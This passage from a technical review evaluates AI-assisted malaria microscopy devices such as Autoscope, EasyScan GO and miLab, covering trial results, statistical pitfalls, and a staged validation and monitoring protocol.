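The researchers need these numbers in each group for which they want a separate answer. If only one in ten of the 139 infected patients has fewer than 200 p/µL, the study has 14 patients in the range that matters most. Detecting 13 of them gives a sensitivity of 93%, with an interval from 69% to 99%. Delahunt and colleagues therefore estimate the limit of detection from S and F, which do not require many patients near the limit.

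Researchers can also recruit extra patients with known infections, which makes a study much cheaper. This gives a fair estimate of sensitivity if the extra patients have the same mix of species and parasite densities as the clinic's own infected patients. But it raises the prevalence in the study, so the share of positive results that are correct will be too high.

### Resampling patients

The formula above does not work for a score that pools many cells or photographs, because results from the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. Researchers can instead resample patients, including all of a patient's cells each time that patient is drawn, and use the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. *EMFE* used this method, called the patient-level bootstrap, with its 40 test patients.

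The resulting interval was more than twice as wide as it would have been if the 5,643 cells had been independent. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so those cells provided about as much information as 800 independent ones.

Resampling fails when the score is perfect. If all 50 uninfected patients tested negative, every resampled group would also have a specificity of 100%, and the confidence interval would have no width. In that case, researchers should use a formula for proportions, such as the Wilson interval, which gives the 93% lower limit above.

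Patients from one clinic also resemble each other. A study that aims to predict performance at new clinics should resample whole clinics, then patients within them. With two or three clinics the result will be very rough, so it is better to report each clinic separately.

### What a positive result means in a clinic

Clinicians need to know how likely a result is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the corresponding share of negative results. Both depend on the proportion of the clinic's patients who have malaria. The table applies the pooled sensitivity of 89.2% and specificity of 89.7% to 1,000 patients.

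| | 5% of patients infected | 40% of patients infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive result | 45 | 357 |
| Infected, negative result | 5 | 43 |
| Uninfected, positive result | 98 | 62 |
| Uninfected, negative result | 852 | 538 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 85% |
| Negative predictive value | 99% | 93% |

Where malaria is rare, more than two thirds of positive results are wrong, but a negative result lowers the chance of infection from 5% to about 0.6%. Where malaria is common, most positive results are right, but about one in 13 patients with a negative result has the disease, so a clinician there has more reason to repeat the test if the fever continues.

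For 90% of its positive results to be correct at 5% prevalence, the device would need a specificity of about 99.5% at the same sensitivity. At 40% prevalence, it would need about 93.4%.

The pooled averages are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 83.7% to 93.1% for sensitivity and 81.2% to 94.6% for specificity. At 5% prevalence, the positive predictive value could range from about 19%, if both are at the low ends of their intervals, to about 48%, if both are at the high ends.

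A predictive value from a study applies only to places with a similar prevalence. Addae and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 98% at 35% prevalence. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the value would be about 83% at 5% prevalence. At that lower prevalence, it would be about 58% if the true specificity were 96.4%, the lower end of its interval.

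## What happened when devices were tested on patients

Few malaria systems have got far enough for anyone to calculate their predictive value. In *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories*, von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues (2026) screened 3,403 papers for microscopes that read samples with AI and kept 22. A study qualified only if the microscope photographed the sample without a person choosing the fields, the software gave one result per sample, and the researchers compared that result with a standard test. Twelve of the 22 studies dealt with blood, and some of those counted blood cells instead of parasites.

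### Autoscope in the laboratory and in Peru

A thick-film system that began as a prototype called Autoscope has the longest record of patient testing. Yang and colleagues cite an early version that detected infections of about 300 p/µL at 92% specificity in 143 patients. By 2017, Mehanian and colleagues had added a convolutional neural network and lowered the limit of detection to about 100 p/µL at 90% specificity in 195 patients. They judged the prototype accurate enough on *P. falciparum* to earn Level 1, WHO's top grade for human microscopists.

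*Automated microscopy for routine malaria diagnosis* describes a 2016 trial at two clinics near Iquitos, Peru, which enrolled 700 consecutive patients aged 5 to 75 with fever. Autoscope read the thick film, expert microscopists read the same slide, and PCR was the reference. The developers had set the decision threshold in advance, aiming for a specificity above 90%.

At San Juan, the larger clinic, Autoscope detected 72% of the 123 infected patients and cleared 85% of the 177 uninfected ones. The microscopists detected 68% and cleared 100%. At Santa Clara, Autoscope detected 52% of 151 infected patients and cleared 70% of 249 uninfected ones. The microscopists detected 42% and cleared 97%. Nearly half of Autoscope's positive results at Santa Clara were wrong.

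The researchers attributed much of the gap between the clinics to the amount of blood on the slides. Autoscope photographs a fixed area of the film, which should contain at least 600 white cells, or 0.1 µL of blood at the 6,000 per µL assumed in Peru. About 84% of San Juan's slides had that many, but only 39% of Santa Clara's did. With less blood, the parasite count per white cell is noisier, and more uninfected patients cross the threshold by chance.

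Blood volume cannot fully explain the gap, because Autoscope still did worse on Santa Clara's slides after the researchers left out those with fewer than 600 white cells. The 72% and 85% figures also cover all of San Juan's slides, including the 16% with too little blood. The developers had trained the software on about 150 high-quality films, and Santa Clara's slides may have differed from those films in other ways too.

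The paper's abstract is generous in calling Autoscope "on par with routine microscopy" when slides held enough blood. At San Juan it gave about 27 false positives, while the microscopists gave none. On slides with more than 1,000 white cells, its specificity reached 98% but its sensitivity was 60%, and the researchers conclude that trained microscopists performed better. Autoscope also often failed to identify the most dangerous species, *P. falciparum*. It correctly reported 7 of 21 such infections at San Juan and 2 of 52 at Santa Clara, while the microscopists identified about 13 and 16, respectively.

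The researchers estimate Autoscope's limit of detection at about 100 p/µL at San Juan and 200 p/µL at Santa Clara, and the microscopists' at about 100 p/µL and 50 p/µL. No slide from San Juan had a manual count below 100 p/µL, so the trial could not have shown a lower limit there for either Autoscope or the microscopists.

### EasyScan GO on reference slides

Autoscope's successor, EasyScan GO, is a scanning microscope made by Motic that runs an improved version of the same software. In *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO*, Das, Vongpromek and colleagues (2022) found that the system had 89% sensitivity and 97% specificity against expert microscopy in Thailand and Indonesia in 2016–2017.

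Horning and colleagues then ran the device on the WHO-type slide set described in the previous section. Its two errors on the 35 detection slides were missed *P. falciparum* infections, at 112 and 175 p/µL. The device scanned an average of about 8,000 white cells per slide, equivalent to about a microlitre of blood, so it probably imaged a hundred or more parasites on each of the two missed films. It missed the infections because the software could not tell enough of the parasites from the background, not because of bad luck in sampling.

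Test conditions were favourable in one respect, because the developers had tuned the final diagnostic settings partly on 48 other slides from the same slide bank. The 83% species score counts each correctly cleared negative slide as a correct species, but the device named the right species on nine of the 15 infected slides.

### Eleven countries

Das and colleagues tested EasyScan GO at 11 sites in Africa, Asia and South America in 2018 and 2019. They enrolled patients aged six months to 75 years who had fever but not severe malaria. Each site had to supply at least 80 infected and 80 uninfected slides, so 43% of the 2,250 slides were positive, far more than in most clinics. The device read only the thick film and examined 0.125 to 0.75 µL of blood. Two microscopists at each site provided the reference, with a third reading when they disagreed. None of the sites had contributed slides to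 the software's training or tuning.

The device's sensitivity was 91.1% and its specificity 75.6%. An expert in Bangkok, working blind, had graded a random sample of each site's slides for staining, smear quality and debris, and the researchers split the sites into two groups by grade. Specificity was 85.1% at the sites with better slides and 51.5% at the others, where the device called almost half of the uninfected patients positive. Those sites supplied 28% of the uninfected slides but accounted for 56% of the false positives.

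A film with much more debris than the developers allowed for crosses the decision threshold even when it contains no parasites. Debris also pushes some light infections above it, which is probably why sensitivity was higher at the sites with worse slides (94.2% against 89.1%).

Sensitivity rose with parasite density, from 57% below 200 p/µL to 90% between 200 and 2,000 and at least 95% above that. The 57% overstates how well the software detected parasites, because debris alone could have pushed some of these slides over the threshold. If it did so for 24% of them, as it did with the uninfected slides, then parasites produced the positive result in only about 43% of the rest. Das and colleagues put the limit of detection of the most advanced systems, including EasyScan GO, at around 100–150 p/µL. If that limit means 95% detection, their own results do not support it, since the device found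 only 90% of infections between 200 and 2,000 p/µL.

The analysis also leaves out 98 slides on which the device gave no valid result. Forty of them were infected, and counting those 40 as missed would lower sensitivity to about 87%.

Only 23% of automated parasite counts fell within 25% of the microscopists' count, and two readings of one slide on the same device could differ threefold.

### Travellers in London

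A London study had a mix of patients closer to a real clinic's. *Evaluation of an automated microscope using machine learning* (Rees-Channer, Bachman and colleagues, 2023) used leftover blood from 1,202 adults who had fallen ill after visiting malarial countries. Expert microscopists found parasites in 113 of them. EasyScan GO, this time using thick films to detect parasites and thin films to identify species, detected 99 of the 113 (88%) and gave negative results for 89% of the other 1,089.

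The developers aimed for 90% specificity and came very close in London. Even so, 122 of the device's 221 positive results (55%) were false alarms. The device's report includes thumbnail pictures of the suspected parasites, which a microscopist can check quickly. If microscopists had checked only the positive results, the number of patients needing a human reader would have fallen from 1,202 to 221, but 14 infections would have been missed.

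Most of the infections the device missed relative to PCR had fewer than 50 p/µL, and the microscopists missed many of the same ones. The device also flagged a few infections that PCR had found and the microscopists had missed, but it reported far more parasites than the PCR result suggested. The researchers suspect that debris triggered these detections.

In the London data, the software assumed a white cell count of 8,000 per µL, but the patients averaged 5,430. Using each patient's own white cell count raised the share of parasite counts within 25% of the reference from about a third to a half.

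The table gathers the results of EasyScan GO against expert readers.

| Slides | Infected | Uninfected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-type set | 15 | 20 | 87% | 100% |
| London travellers | 113 | 1,089 | 88% | 89% |
| 11 countries, sites with better slides | 585 | 879 | 89% | 85% |
| 11 countries, sites with worse slides | 344 | 344 | 94% | 52% |

Sensitivity varies by at most seven percentage points, while specificity varies by nearly fifty. When comparing the trials, it helps to check which rows a summary uses. Rees-Channer and colleagues, for example, give the 11-country results as 91% sensitivity and 85% specificity, but the first figure comes from all sites and the second from only the better ones, so no group of slides produced both.

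### Phone software in Sudan

Malaria Screener is a phone app that reads photographs taken through the eyepiece of an ordinary microscope. A person chooses the fields. Yu, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-level performance evaluation of a smartphone-based malaria diagnostic application*, tested it on thick films at two rural hospitals near Khartoum. They recruited 190 patients, about half of them infected, and excluded anyone with severe disease or recent antimalarial treatment. The two reference standards were PCR and readings by microscopists with WHO Level 1 certificates.

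The researchers set the threshold using patients from one hospital and tested the app on 85 patients from the other, excluding *P. vivax*, which the app could not handle. The app detected all 40 patients who were positive by microscopy but correctly classified only 23 of the 45 who were negative, a specificity of 51%. PCR found eight more infections among those 45, three of which the app had flagged. Measured against PCR, the app's sensitivity was therefore 90% and its specificity 49%.

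Only one of the 40 infected patients had fewer than 1,000 p/µL, so the perfect sensitivity is little evidence that the app can detect light infections. The way the app combined its results probably contributed a lot to the low specificity. It averaged the confidence scores of all the suspected parasites in each photograph, then averaged the photographs. This average doesn't depend on the number of suspected parasites, so a healthy person with two specks scored at 0.9 gets the same result as a patient with 200 parasites scored at 0.9.

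After the study, the researchers replaced this rule with a threshold on the number of suspected parasites. With the new rule, the app missed three infections and raised four false alarms on the same 85 patients, for a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 91.1%. Total errors fell from 22 to seven with no change to the detector. The new rule still needs a test on new patients because the researchers tried it after seeing the old one fail, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously.

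They also ran the photographs through PVF-Net, software that Kassim and colleagues had developed on patients in Bangladesh, without adjusting it for Sudan. PVF-Net also handles *P. vivax*, so the test covered 189 patients from both hospitals. Sensitivity was 86.9% and specificity 78.9% against microscopy, and 81.1% and 80.8% against PCR. In Bangladesh, the software had detected 98.7% of infected patients.

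PVF-Net found all 51 patients with more than 10,000 p/µL, 31 of the 40 with 1,000 to 10,000, and four of the eight with fewer. The app's operators were supposed to photograph enough blood to cover 1,000 white cells. That is an eighth of a microlitre, which contains about 125 parasites in a patient with 1,000 p/µL. The nine misses in the middle group were therefore due far more to the software and its thresholds than to the amount of blood.

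### miLab in Spain and Ghana

Two studies of the miLab, the cartridge-based thin-film device described earlier, appeared in early 2026, and their results look very different at first.

In *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*, Martín-Ramírez, Lanza-Suárez and colleagues (2026) tested 400 samples that Spanish hospitals had sent to the national malaria laboratory, mostly from travellers and migrants. PCR found malaria in 329 of them. Against a microscopist reading thin films, the device had 92.1% sensitivity and 89.4% specificity. Against PCR, it had 62.8% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity.

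The microscopist was a weak reference because thin films are poor for detecting light infections. PCR confirmed infection in 15 of the 18 samples that were positive on the device but negative according to the microscopist.

An expert had to settle 63 of the 400 samples, which the device marked "review needed", although Martín-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the device matched conventional microscopy without needing expert microscopists. The device returned an error or an incomplete result for another 50, so it reached a result by itself on 287 samples (72%). The sensitivity of 62.8% includes the expert's decisions and leaves out the 50 failed samples, 44 of which were infected according to PCR. If those 44 counted as missed, sensitivity would be 54%.

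In the Ghanaian study from the previous section, the device had 94.2% sensitivity and 99.0% specificity against PCR. Addae and colleagues give its detection threshold as 9 p/µL, the lowest density it measured in any patient. That threshold is inconsistent with the stated settings, because the device examines about 200,000 red cells, and one parasite among that many corresponds to 25 p/µL. The lowest reading is also not a limit of detection, which cannot be below about 75 p/µL for that much blood.

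The six infections the device missed had densities of 64, 124, 192, 192, 1,080 and 12,760 p/µL by microscopy. Addae and colleagues attribute most of the misses to low density. If the microscopists' counts are right, though, the device's 0.04 µL sample would hold nearly eight parasites at 192 p/µL, and only the lightest infection had much chance of leaving the sample empty. The device's density estimates averaged about a quarter of the microscopists'. Addae and colleagues consider this underestimate acceptable for clinical use, but it is far outside the 25% margin in WHO's standard.

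The table compares miLab with human readers on the same patients in five groups, with PCR as the reference. This comparison makes the two miLab studies easier to reconcile.

| Trial | Device | Device: sensitivity / specificity | Microscopists: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Juan, Peru | Autoscope | 72% / 85% | 68% / 100% |
| Santa Clara, Peru | Autoscope | 52% / 70% | 42% / 97% |
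| Sudan | PVF-Net | 81% / 81% | about 90% / 100% |
| Spain | miLab | 63% / 95% | 62% / 100% |
| Ghana | miLab | 94% / 99% | 86% / 98% |

The miLab's sensitivity was 31 percentage points higher in Ghana than in Spain, but the microscopists' sensitivity was also higher in Ghana, by 24 points, so most of the difference came from the patients. Some of the samples sent to the Spanish laboratory were from people without symptoms, who often have too few parasites to see under a microscope.

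Von Bahr and colleagues found that AI-supported microscopy was more sensitive than manual microscopy in six of the seven studies that allowed a comparison. Sensitivity alone is a poor basis for choosing between them, as the table shows. At Santa Clara, Autoscope flagged 52% of infected patients but also 30% of uninfected ones, a difference of 22 points. The microscopists flagged 42% and 3%, a difference of 39 points. In London, EasyScan GO was about as sensitive to PCR-confirmed infections as the microscopists, but its specificity was 89%, compared with their 100%. Only the Ghanaian trial shows a device clearly outperforming the human readers without more false alarms, and those readers were mostly routine microscopists.

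### Which causes of failure recur

The best-supported cause of false alarms is debris on the slides. The specificity of EasyScan GO was 34 percentage points lower at the sites where an independent expert had found the slides to be worse, and the microscopists at those sites read the same slides without difficulty. But the sites may have differed in other ways, and none of these trials compared good and bad smears of the same patient's blood. Das and colleagues suggest resetting the threshold with a small batch of slides from each new site, but they did not test this.

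Light infections were harder to detect in every trial that reported results by parasite density. Examining too little blood contributed to the poor results at Santa Clara, but EasyScan GO examined several times as much blood as a microscopist does and still missed light infections. Rees-Channer and colleagues say that false positives are the practical limit on detection, which agrees with the calculations in the section on thresholds.

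Devices also repeatedly confuse the rarer species. In London, EasyScan GO never reported *P. ovale* or *P. malariae*, although six patients had one or the other. The usual explanation, which is plausible, is that developers have few training images of these species, but none of these groups has shown that more images solve the problem.

The most worrying failures, and the least understood, are missed infections with high parasite densities. EasyScan GO missed about one in 20 infections between 16,000 and 200,000 p/µL in the 11-country study, and an infection with roughly 35,000 p/µL in London. The miLab missed an infection with 12,760 p/µL in Ghana. Such patients have parasites in nearly every thick-film field. The London researchers suspect that their patient had recently taken antimalarial drugs, since the parasites seemed to have lost their cytoplasm. Addae and colleagues mention smear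 faults, unusual parasite shapes and classification errors. These are guesses about individual slides, and a study that collected such cases from several trials would be more useful than another average accuracy figure.

Scans failed often enough to matter, on 4% of slides in the 11-country study and 12.5% of samples in Spain. Burst red cells caused seven of the 50 Spanish failures. Samples there took up to five days to reach the laboratory, which may explain some of the other failures.

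### Pooling ten studies

The January 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic*, combines ten studies, including most of these trials. The pooled sensitivity of 89.2% and specificity of 89.7% quoted in the previous section come from its full text, which is the source to cite for the overall figures. Its abstract gives the pooled result as 87.7% and 91.4%, but its next sentence attributes the same figures to the nine studies that used microscopy as the reference, which is where they belong.

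The review counts 6,754 patients, but some of these are slides, and some people probably appear twice. The total includes the 55 slides of the WHO-type set and all 2,250 slides from the 11-country study, where two sites also collected slides at follow-up visits. Two Sudanese studies, with 189 and 190 people, recruited at the same two places and probably tested the same patients with different devices.

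The review describes its subject as AI in general, but its pooled figures are in effect an average of two product lines. Four of the ten studies, with 62% of the people, tested Autoscope or EasyScan GO, and three more, with 33%, tested the miLab. The remaining three studies, which included a 2025 Spanish test of a robotic microscope on 46 samples, covered 299 people.

It is also unreliable on whether each study tested the software on outside data. It marks the 11-country study "unclear", although Das and colleagues state that the software was not trained or tuned on slides from their sites. It marks the WHO-type slide test "yes", although the developers had tuned the software on other slides from the same bank.

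The review concludes that AI performs at WHO Level 2 because both pooled figures lie between 80% and 90%. This conclusion would be wrong even without the mismatch between patients and panel slides explained earlier. A specificity of 89.7% means a false positive rate of 10.3%, which is Level 4 under the research standard. Even the top of its 95% interval, 94.6%, would reach only Level 3. The review also did not pool results for species identification or counting, and a reader's level is the lowest of the three grades.

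Das and colleagues graded EasyScan GO at Level 2 for detection and species identification, and at Level 4 for parasite counting and false positives. A human candidate with those results would be rated Level 4 overall.

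## A staged protocol from development to routine use

EasyScan GO received a good grade on reference slides, but at the sites with worse slides it wrongly classified almost half of the uninfected patients as positive. Running the software on a batch of uninfected slides from each site first would have taken far less work than collecting 2,250 slides, and would probably have exposed the problem. A staged protocol starts with small tests like this and sets a pass mark for each, so that weak software fails early.

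The measurements in the protocol below come mainly from Delahunt and colleagues. The order broadly follows the *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules. The freeze fixes thresholds before testing because von Bahr and colleagues found published studies in which researchers had set them on the test slides. The pass marks are proposals based on the calculations in earlier sections, and no regulator has set them.

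| Stage | Measure | Pass | Typical failure | Who runs it | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Patients, setting, smear, reader's role, LoD, specificity, blood volume (V) | Written down before testing, with 3 ÷ V below the claimed LoD | "Detects malaria", with no parasite density | Developers, clinicians and the malaria programme | Delahunt and colleagues; IMDRF |
| 2. Develop | Object scores for each patient | No patient in two sets, and the test clinics untouched | Scores drop once patients are kept together | Developers | IMDRF |
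| 3. Estimate | F, S and LoD on new patients | Estimated LoD well below the claimed one | Thousands of false positives per µL | Developers | Delahunt and colleagues |
| 4. Freeze | Software version, both cut-offs, rule for failed scans | No changes after this date | A threshold moved after the test | Developers, with a copy held by an outsider | von Bahr and colleagues |
| 5. External slides | Detection at 80–200 p/µL, and false alarms | No more misses than agreed beforehand | Heavy infections found, light ones missed | A reference laboratory | WHO slide test |
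| 6. Prospective study | Sensitivity by density and species, specificity, failed scans | Confidence intervals meet the claim, and no site falls clearly short | One clinic with many false alarms | Independent researchers with blinded readers | IMDRF |
| 7. Monitor | Positive results, confirmed share, volume, failed scans | Within limits set in advance | More false alarms after a change of stain | Manufacturer and the laboratory's quality programme | IMDRF |

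### Stating the claim

Delahunt and colleagues argue that software must do at least as well as current practice, because clinicians will not lower their standard of care. That makes a detection limit of 100 p/µL at 90% specificity a minimum. Expert microscopists routinely detect about 50 p/µL, so software meant to replace an expert must do the same. A performance claim should also state the price, the power supply and the time per patient, since software that takes an hour per slide may be useless in a busy clinic.

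IMDRF recommends choosing the metrics, acceptance criteria and statistical methods at this point. It also suggests that developers consider whether a simpler, rule-based program would be enough. Developers can use the sampling limit, 3 ÷ V, to rule out a claim before training a network.

### How the bar changes with the reader's role

Under the IMDRF draft, the acceptable error rate depends on how serious the disease is, whether a later check can catch mistakes, and whether treatment follows automatically. For malaria software, much of this depends on whether a person reviews the result.

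If the software is the sole reader, both kinds of error reach the patient, so it needs the full LoD and specificity.

If a person checks the software's positive results, many more false alarms are acceptable. Von Bahr and colleagues cite one study as evidence for this. In *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites*, Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) tested the miLab on 190 patients at two health centres in Sudan. PCR found malaria in 112 of them. The device flagged 102 of the infected patients and 26 of the 78 uninfected ones. Its operators then checked the images for all 128 positive results and rejected 24 of them, 23 correctly and one wrongly.

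Specificity rose from 66.7% to 96.2%, and sensitivity fell from 91.1% to 90.2%. Expert microscopists reading ordinary slides found 100 of the infections and reported no false positives.

The operators reviewed only positive results, so they could not recover the ten infections the device missed. Developers of a first reader should therefore lower the decision threshold to catch lighter infections and let the reviewer remove the extra false alarms. A reviewer who rejects 88% of false alarms, as these operators did, would raise specificity from 75% to 97%. In the earlier worked example (mean F 60, SD 20, S 0.9), accepting 75% specificity instead of 90% lowers the LoD from 65 to 52 p/µL. Von Bahr and colleagues also suggest sending borderline negative results to the reviewer.

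The loss would probably exceed 0.9 points for light infections. Every patient with parasites on a slide had at least 351 p/µL, and the typical density was about 17,700 p/µL, so the reviewers usually had many parasites to look at. With only one or two blurred candidates, they would reject more real infections. It is also unclear how much skill the task needs, because Abdel Hamid and colleagues describe the reviewers as operators with online training but conclude that the device needs "expert intervention".

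Review also takes time. In a clinic where 10% of 1,000 patients have malaria, the same device would send about 391 results for review, including 300 false alarms. IMDRF warns of verification fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, and notes that such problems may develop only after long use. The study should therefore test the reviewer and the device together at a realistic workload.

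In quality control, the software re-reads slides that microscopists have already reported, and an expert checks those where the two readings differ. Suppose microscopists call 900 slides negative and 20 of those contain parasites. Software that catches 60% of the missed infections and wrongly flags 10% of the other slides would select 100 slides, 12 of them with missed infections. A random sample of 100 would contain about two. The software can therefore be useful without matching an expert, but its sensitivity has to be measured on slides that microscopists misread, which are harder than average. The programme should also keep re-reading some slides at random, because it cannot estimate its microscopists' error rate from the disagreements alone.

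### From development to a frozen version

Developers can do the second, third and fourth stages with their own slides. The LoD formula slightly underestimates the LoD, so an estimate of 95 p/µL is weak support for a claim of 100. If the estimate is too high, developers need only improve the software and test it again on new validation patients.

The frozen record should include every choice that affects a patient's result: the software version, the object cut-off, the decision threshold, the assumed cell counts, the minimum blood volume, and what the device reports when a scan fails. Anyone who changes one of these after seeing test results needs new test patients. Von Bahr and colleagues point out that QUADAS-2, the usual checklist for judging bias in diagnostic studies, did not detect this problem, so a "low risk of bias" rating does not rule it out.

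A frozen system can still use a different threshold at each clinic if the procedure for setting the threshold is frozen, including the number of local uninfected slides and the range of values the threshold may take. IMDRF calls this kind of adjustment customization, as distinct from localization, which is retraining the model on local data. In some countries, regulators can approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

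The number of local slides matters because the threshold depends on the standard deviation (SD) of F. If F follows a bell curve, an SD estimated from 10 slides is typically off by about 24%, and one from 50 slides by about 10%. A few very dirty slides make the estimate less stable.

### External slides and the prospective study

The external slides should come from a laboratory that has not supplied training data, and the developers should not see the reference results. A set with 20 positive slides near 100 p/µL is enough to catch a serious weakness. Failing any device that misses four or more would wrongly reject less than 2% of devices that detect 95% of such slides and correctly reject about 89% of those that detect 70%. About two-thirds of devices that detect 85% would still pass, so passing this stage justifies a trial but does not prove the claimed LoD.

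Before the trial, the device can run in what IMDRF calls silent mode, reading patients' blood samples without showing clinicians the results. This reveals failed scans, slow readings and poor local slides without affecting anyone's treatment.

The prospective study then enrols consecutive patients at several clinics and compares the device with PCR and blinded expert readers. The analysis must include every enrolled patient. *Embedded-deep-learning-based sample-to-answer device for on-site malaria diagnosis* describes a miLab test on 555 patients in Malawi. The researchers excluded 67 of them because their reference results conflicted, and the device agreed with the reference in 92% of the remaining 488. Patients with conflicting reference results are probably the hardest to diagnose, so excluding them can inflate agreement. If the device had been wrong on all 67, agreement would have been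 81%.

The researchers should also report sensitivity for parasite density bands that do not overlap. *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax*, a study of 1,650 patients in Ethiopia and Ghana, has one of the more useful breakdowns. The miLab found 94.3% of *P. falciparum* infections above 200 p/µL and 83% of those above 20 p/µL. The second group includes the first, so sensitivity between 20 and 200 p/µL must have been below 83%, by an amount that depends on how many patients were in that range.

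An accuracy trial does not show whether patients receive better treatment or recover faster. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of several diseases and found that none measured patient outcomes. They judged 14 to be at high or very high risk of bias. For malaria, a follow-up study could record whether patients received the right drug and whether those with negative results returned with the same fever.

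### Monitoring after deployment

The manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring, according to IMDRF, but usually depends on the clinics for the data. The share of positive results is the easiest figure to follow, though it can mislead. A clinic that tests 500 patients a month, 5% of them infected, with a device that has 90% sensitivity and specificity would get about 70 positive results. If a new batch of stain lowered specificity to 85%, the number would rise to about 94, an increase well beyond the usual monthly variation of about eight. The same increase would occur if 30 more of the 500 patients had malaria.

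Microscopists can distinguish the stain problem from the outbreak by re-reading the slides the system called positive. They would confirm about a quarter of those slides after the stain problem and about half during the outbreak.

A fall in sensitivity is harder to spot. The clinic's 430 negative results would include only two or three missed infections, so re-reading 50 at random each month would find one about every three or four months. For devices that read ordinary slides, rescanning a stored set of lightly infected slides each month is more efficient. This tests the microscope and the software, but not the clinic's current staining.

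IMDRF also recommends setting triggers for an investigation in advance, watching how often clinicians override the device, and tracking each clinic separately.

### Species as a separate claim

A device can detect an infection but name the wrong species. Delahunt and colleagues recommend a confusion matrix for species because some of these mistakes are more dangerous than others.

This table, based on data published in the Spanish miLab study, shows the 277 patients in whom PCR detected a single species and the device gave a valid result. The results include the expert's decisions on samples that the device had marked "review needed".

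| Species by PCR | *P. falciparum* | *P. vivax* | Both | *P. ovale* | *P. malariae* | Species not named | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P. falciparum* (246) | 156 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| *P. vivax* (10) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| *P. ovale* (11) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *P. malariae* (10) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Martín-Ramírez and colleagues report that 156 of the 163 detected *P. falciparum* infections (95.7%) were identified as the correct species. Across all four species, the figure is 161 of 175 (92.0%). A program that labelled every detected infection *P. falciparum* would have been correct for 163 of the 175 (93.1%).

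The matrix also shows that the device contributed little on the rarer species. All five correct answers in the lower three rows came from the expert's review. On its own, the device reported *P. vivax* in seven samples, but PCR found it in none of them.

Anyone claiming that a device identifies species should report the result for each species, with the number of infections behind it, and state separately how many *P. falciparum* infections the device mistook for something else. WHO's 80% and 90% marks are reasonable targets for each species on a balanced slide set, but a pooled percentage from a region with mostly one species doesn't show that a device meets them.

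### Parasite counts and the 0.99 correlation

An ordinary correlation is almost useless for judging parasite counts because they range from under 100 to over 100,000 per microlitre. These six invented patients illustrate the problem.

| True count (p/µL) | Software's count | Software ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 5 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 0.9 |
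| 100,000 | 105,000 | 1.05 |

The software is wrong by a factor of three or more in four of the six patients, but the correlation between the two columns is 0.999. Correlation depends on squared distances from the average, so the patient with 100,000 p/µL dominates it. An error of 400 p/µL is enormous for the first patient but barely changes the correlation. Using the logarithms of the counts lowers the correlation to 0.88, which better reflects the errors but still does not show the size of a typical one.

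Delahunt and colleagues recommend a Bland–Altman plot instead. It plots the difference between two measurements for each patient against their average. On a logarithmic scale, a difference is a ratio, so a threefold error looks the same at 300 p/µL as at 30,000. The mean difference shows whether the software tends to count too high or too low. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of patients. In the example, the software's average bias is −4%, but the limits run from about a thirteenth of the true count to twelve times the true count.

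Abdel Hamid and colleagues made such a plot for the miLab. The device's counts and the expert's differed by a factor of 2.3 on average, with limits from about 27-fold in one direction to 140-fold in the other. The plot covers 112 patients, but the expert saw parasites in only 100, and the researchers' handling of the other 12 may have widened the limits. After review, the device agreed almost perfectly with the same expert on who had malaria. In Spain, the miLab's counts averaged 11.6% lower than the microscopist's, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Neither figure gives the error for a typical patient, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and a rank correlation would be 1 even if the software halved every count.

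The pass mark could be WHO's 25% margin, or the error of a perfect reader who counts as many cells as the WHO research protocol requires. Delahunt and colleagues give a formula that adds up the software's errors from sampling, classification and volume. Their example software finds 95% of parasites, has a mean F of 50 with an SD of 10, and examines 0.4 µL. Its typical error would be 23% at 200 p/µL, against 28% for the perfect reader. The software's error is larger at 10,000 p/µL (7% against 4%) but much smaller at 50,000 p/µL (6% against 22%), where the protocol switches to a small thin-smear count.

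Researchers can also have a person count the white cells on the test slides. This separates errors in estimating blood volume from errors in finding parasites, because the two need different fixes.

### What WHO, regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

WHO's general documents on medical AI contain principles that developers have to turn into tests. *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* lists topics for developers, regulators and health workers to consider, and is explicitly not intended as guidance or as a regulatory framework. A similar list from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2022), has six headings, including intended use, validation and data quality. ITU (2023) covers clinical evaluation, including in low-resource settings. Harvard Medical School's *Global application of AI-based Medical Devices* describes a framework that WHO and Harvard researchers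 worked on together, covering the evidence developers need from early development to post-market surveillance. Delahunt and colleagues cite WHO's evidence guidelines when they argue that object-level AUC, precision and F1 are unsuitable as evidence for a malaria device.

WHO's *Malaria rapid diagnostic tests, 2nd edition* sets minimum performance requirements for manufacturers who want WHO prequalification of their tests. These requirements do not apply to microscopes, but they show what a malaria-specific standard could look like.

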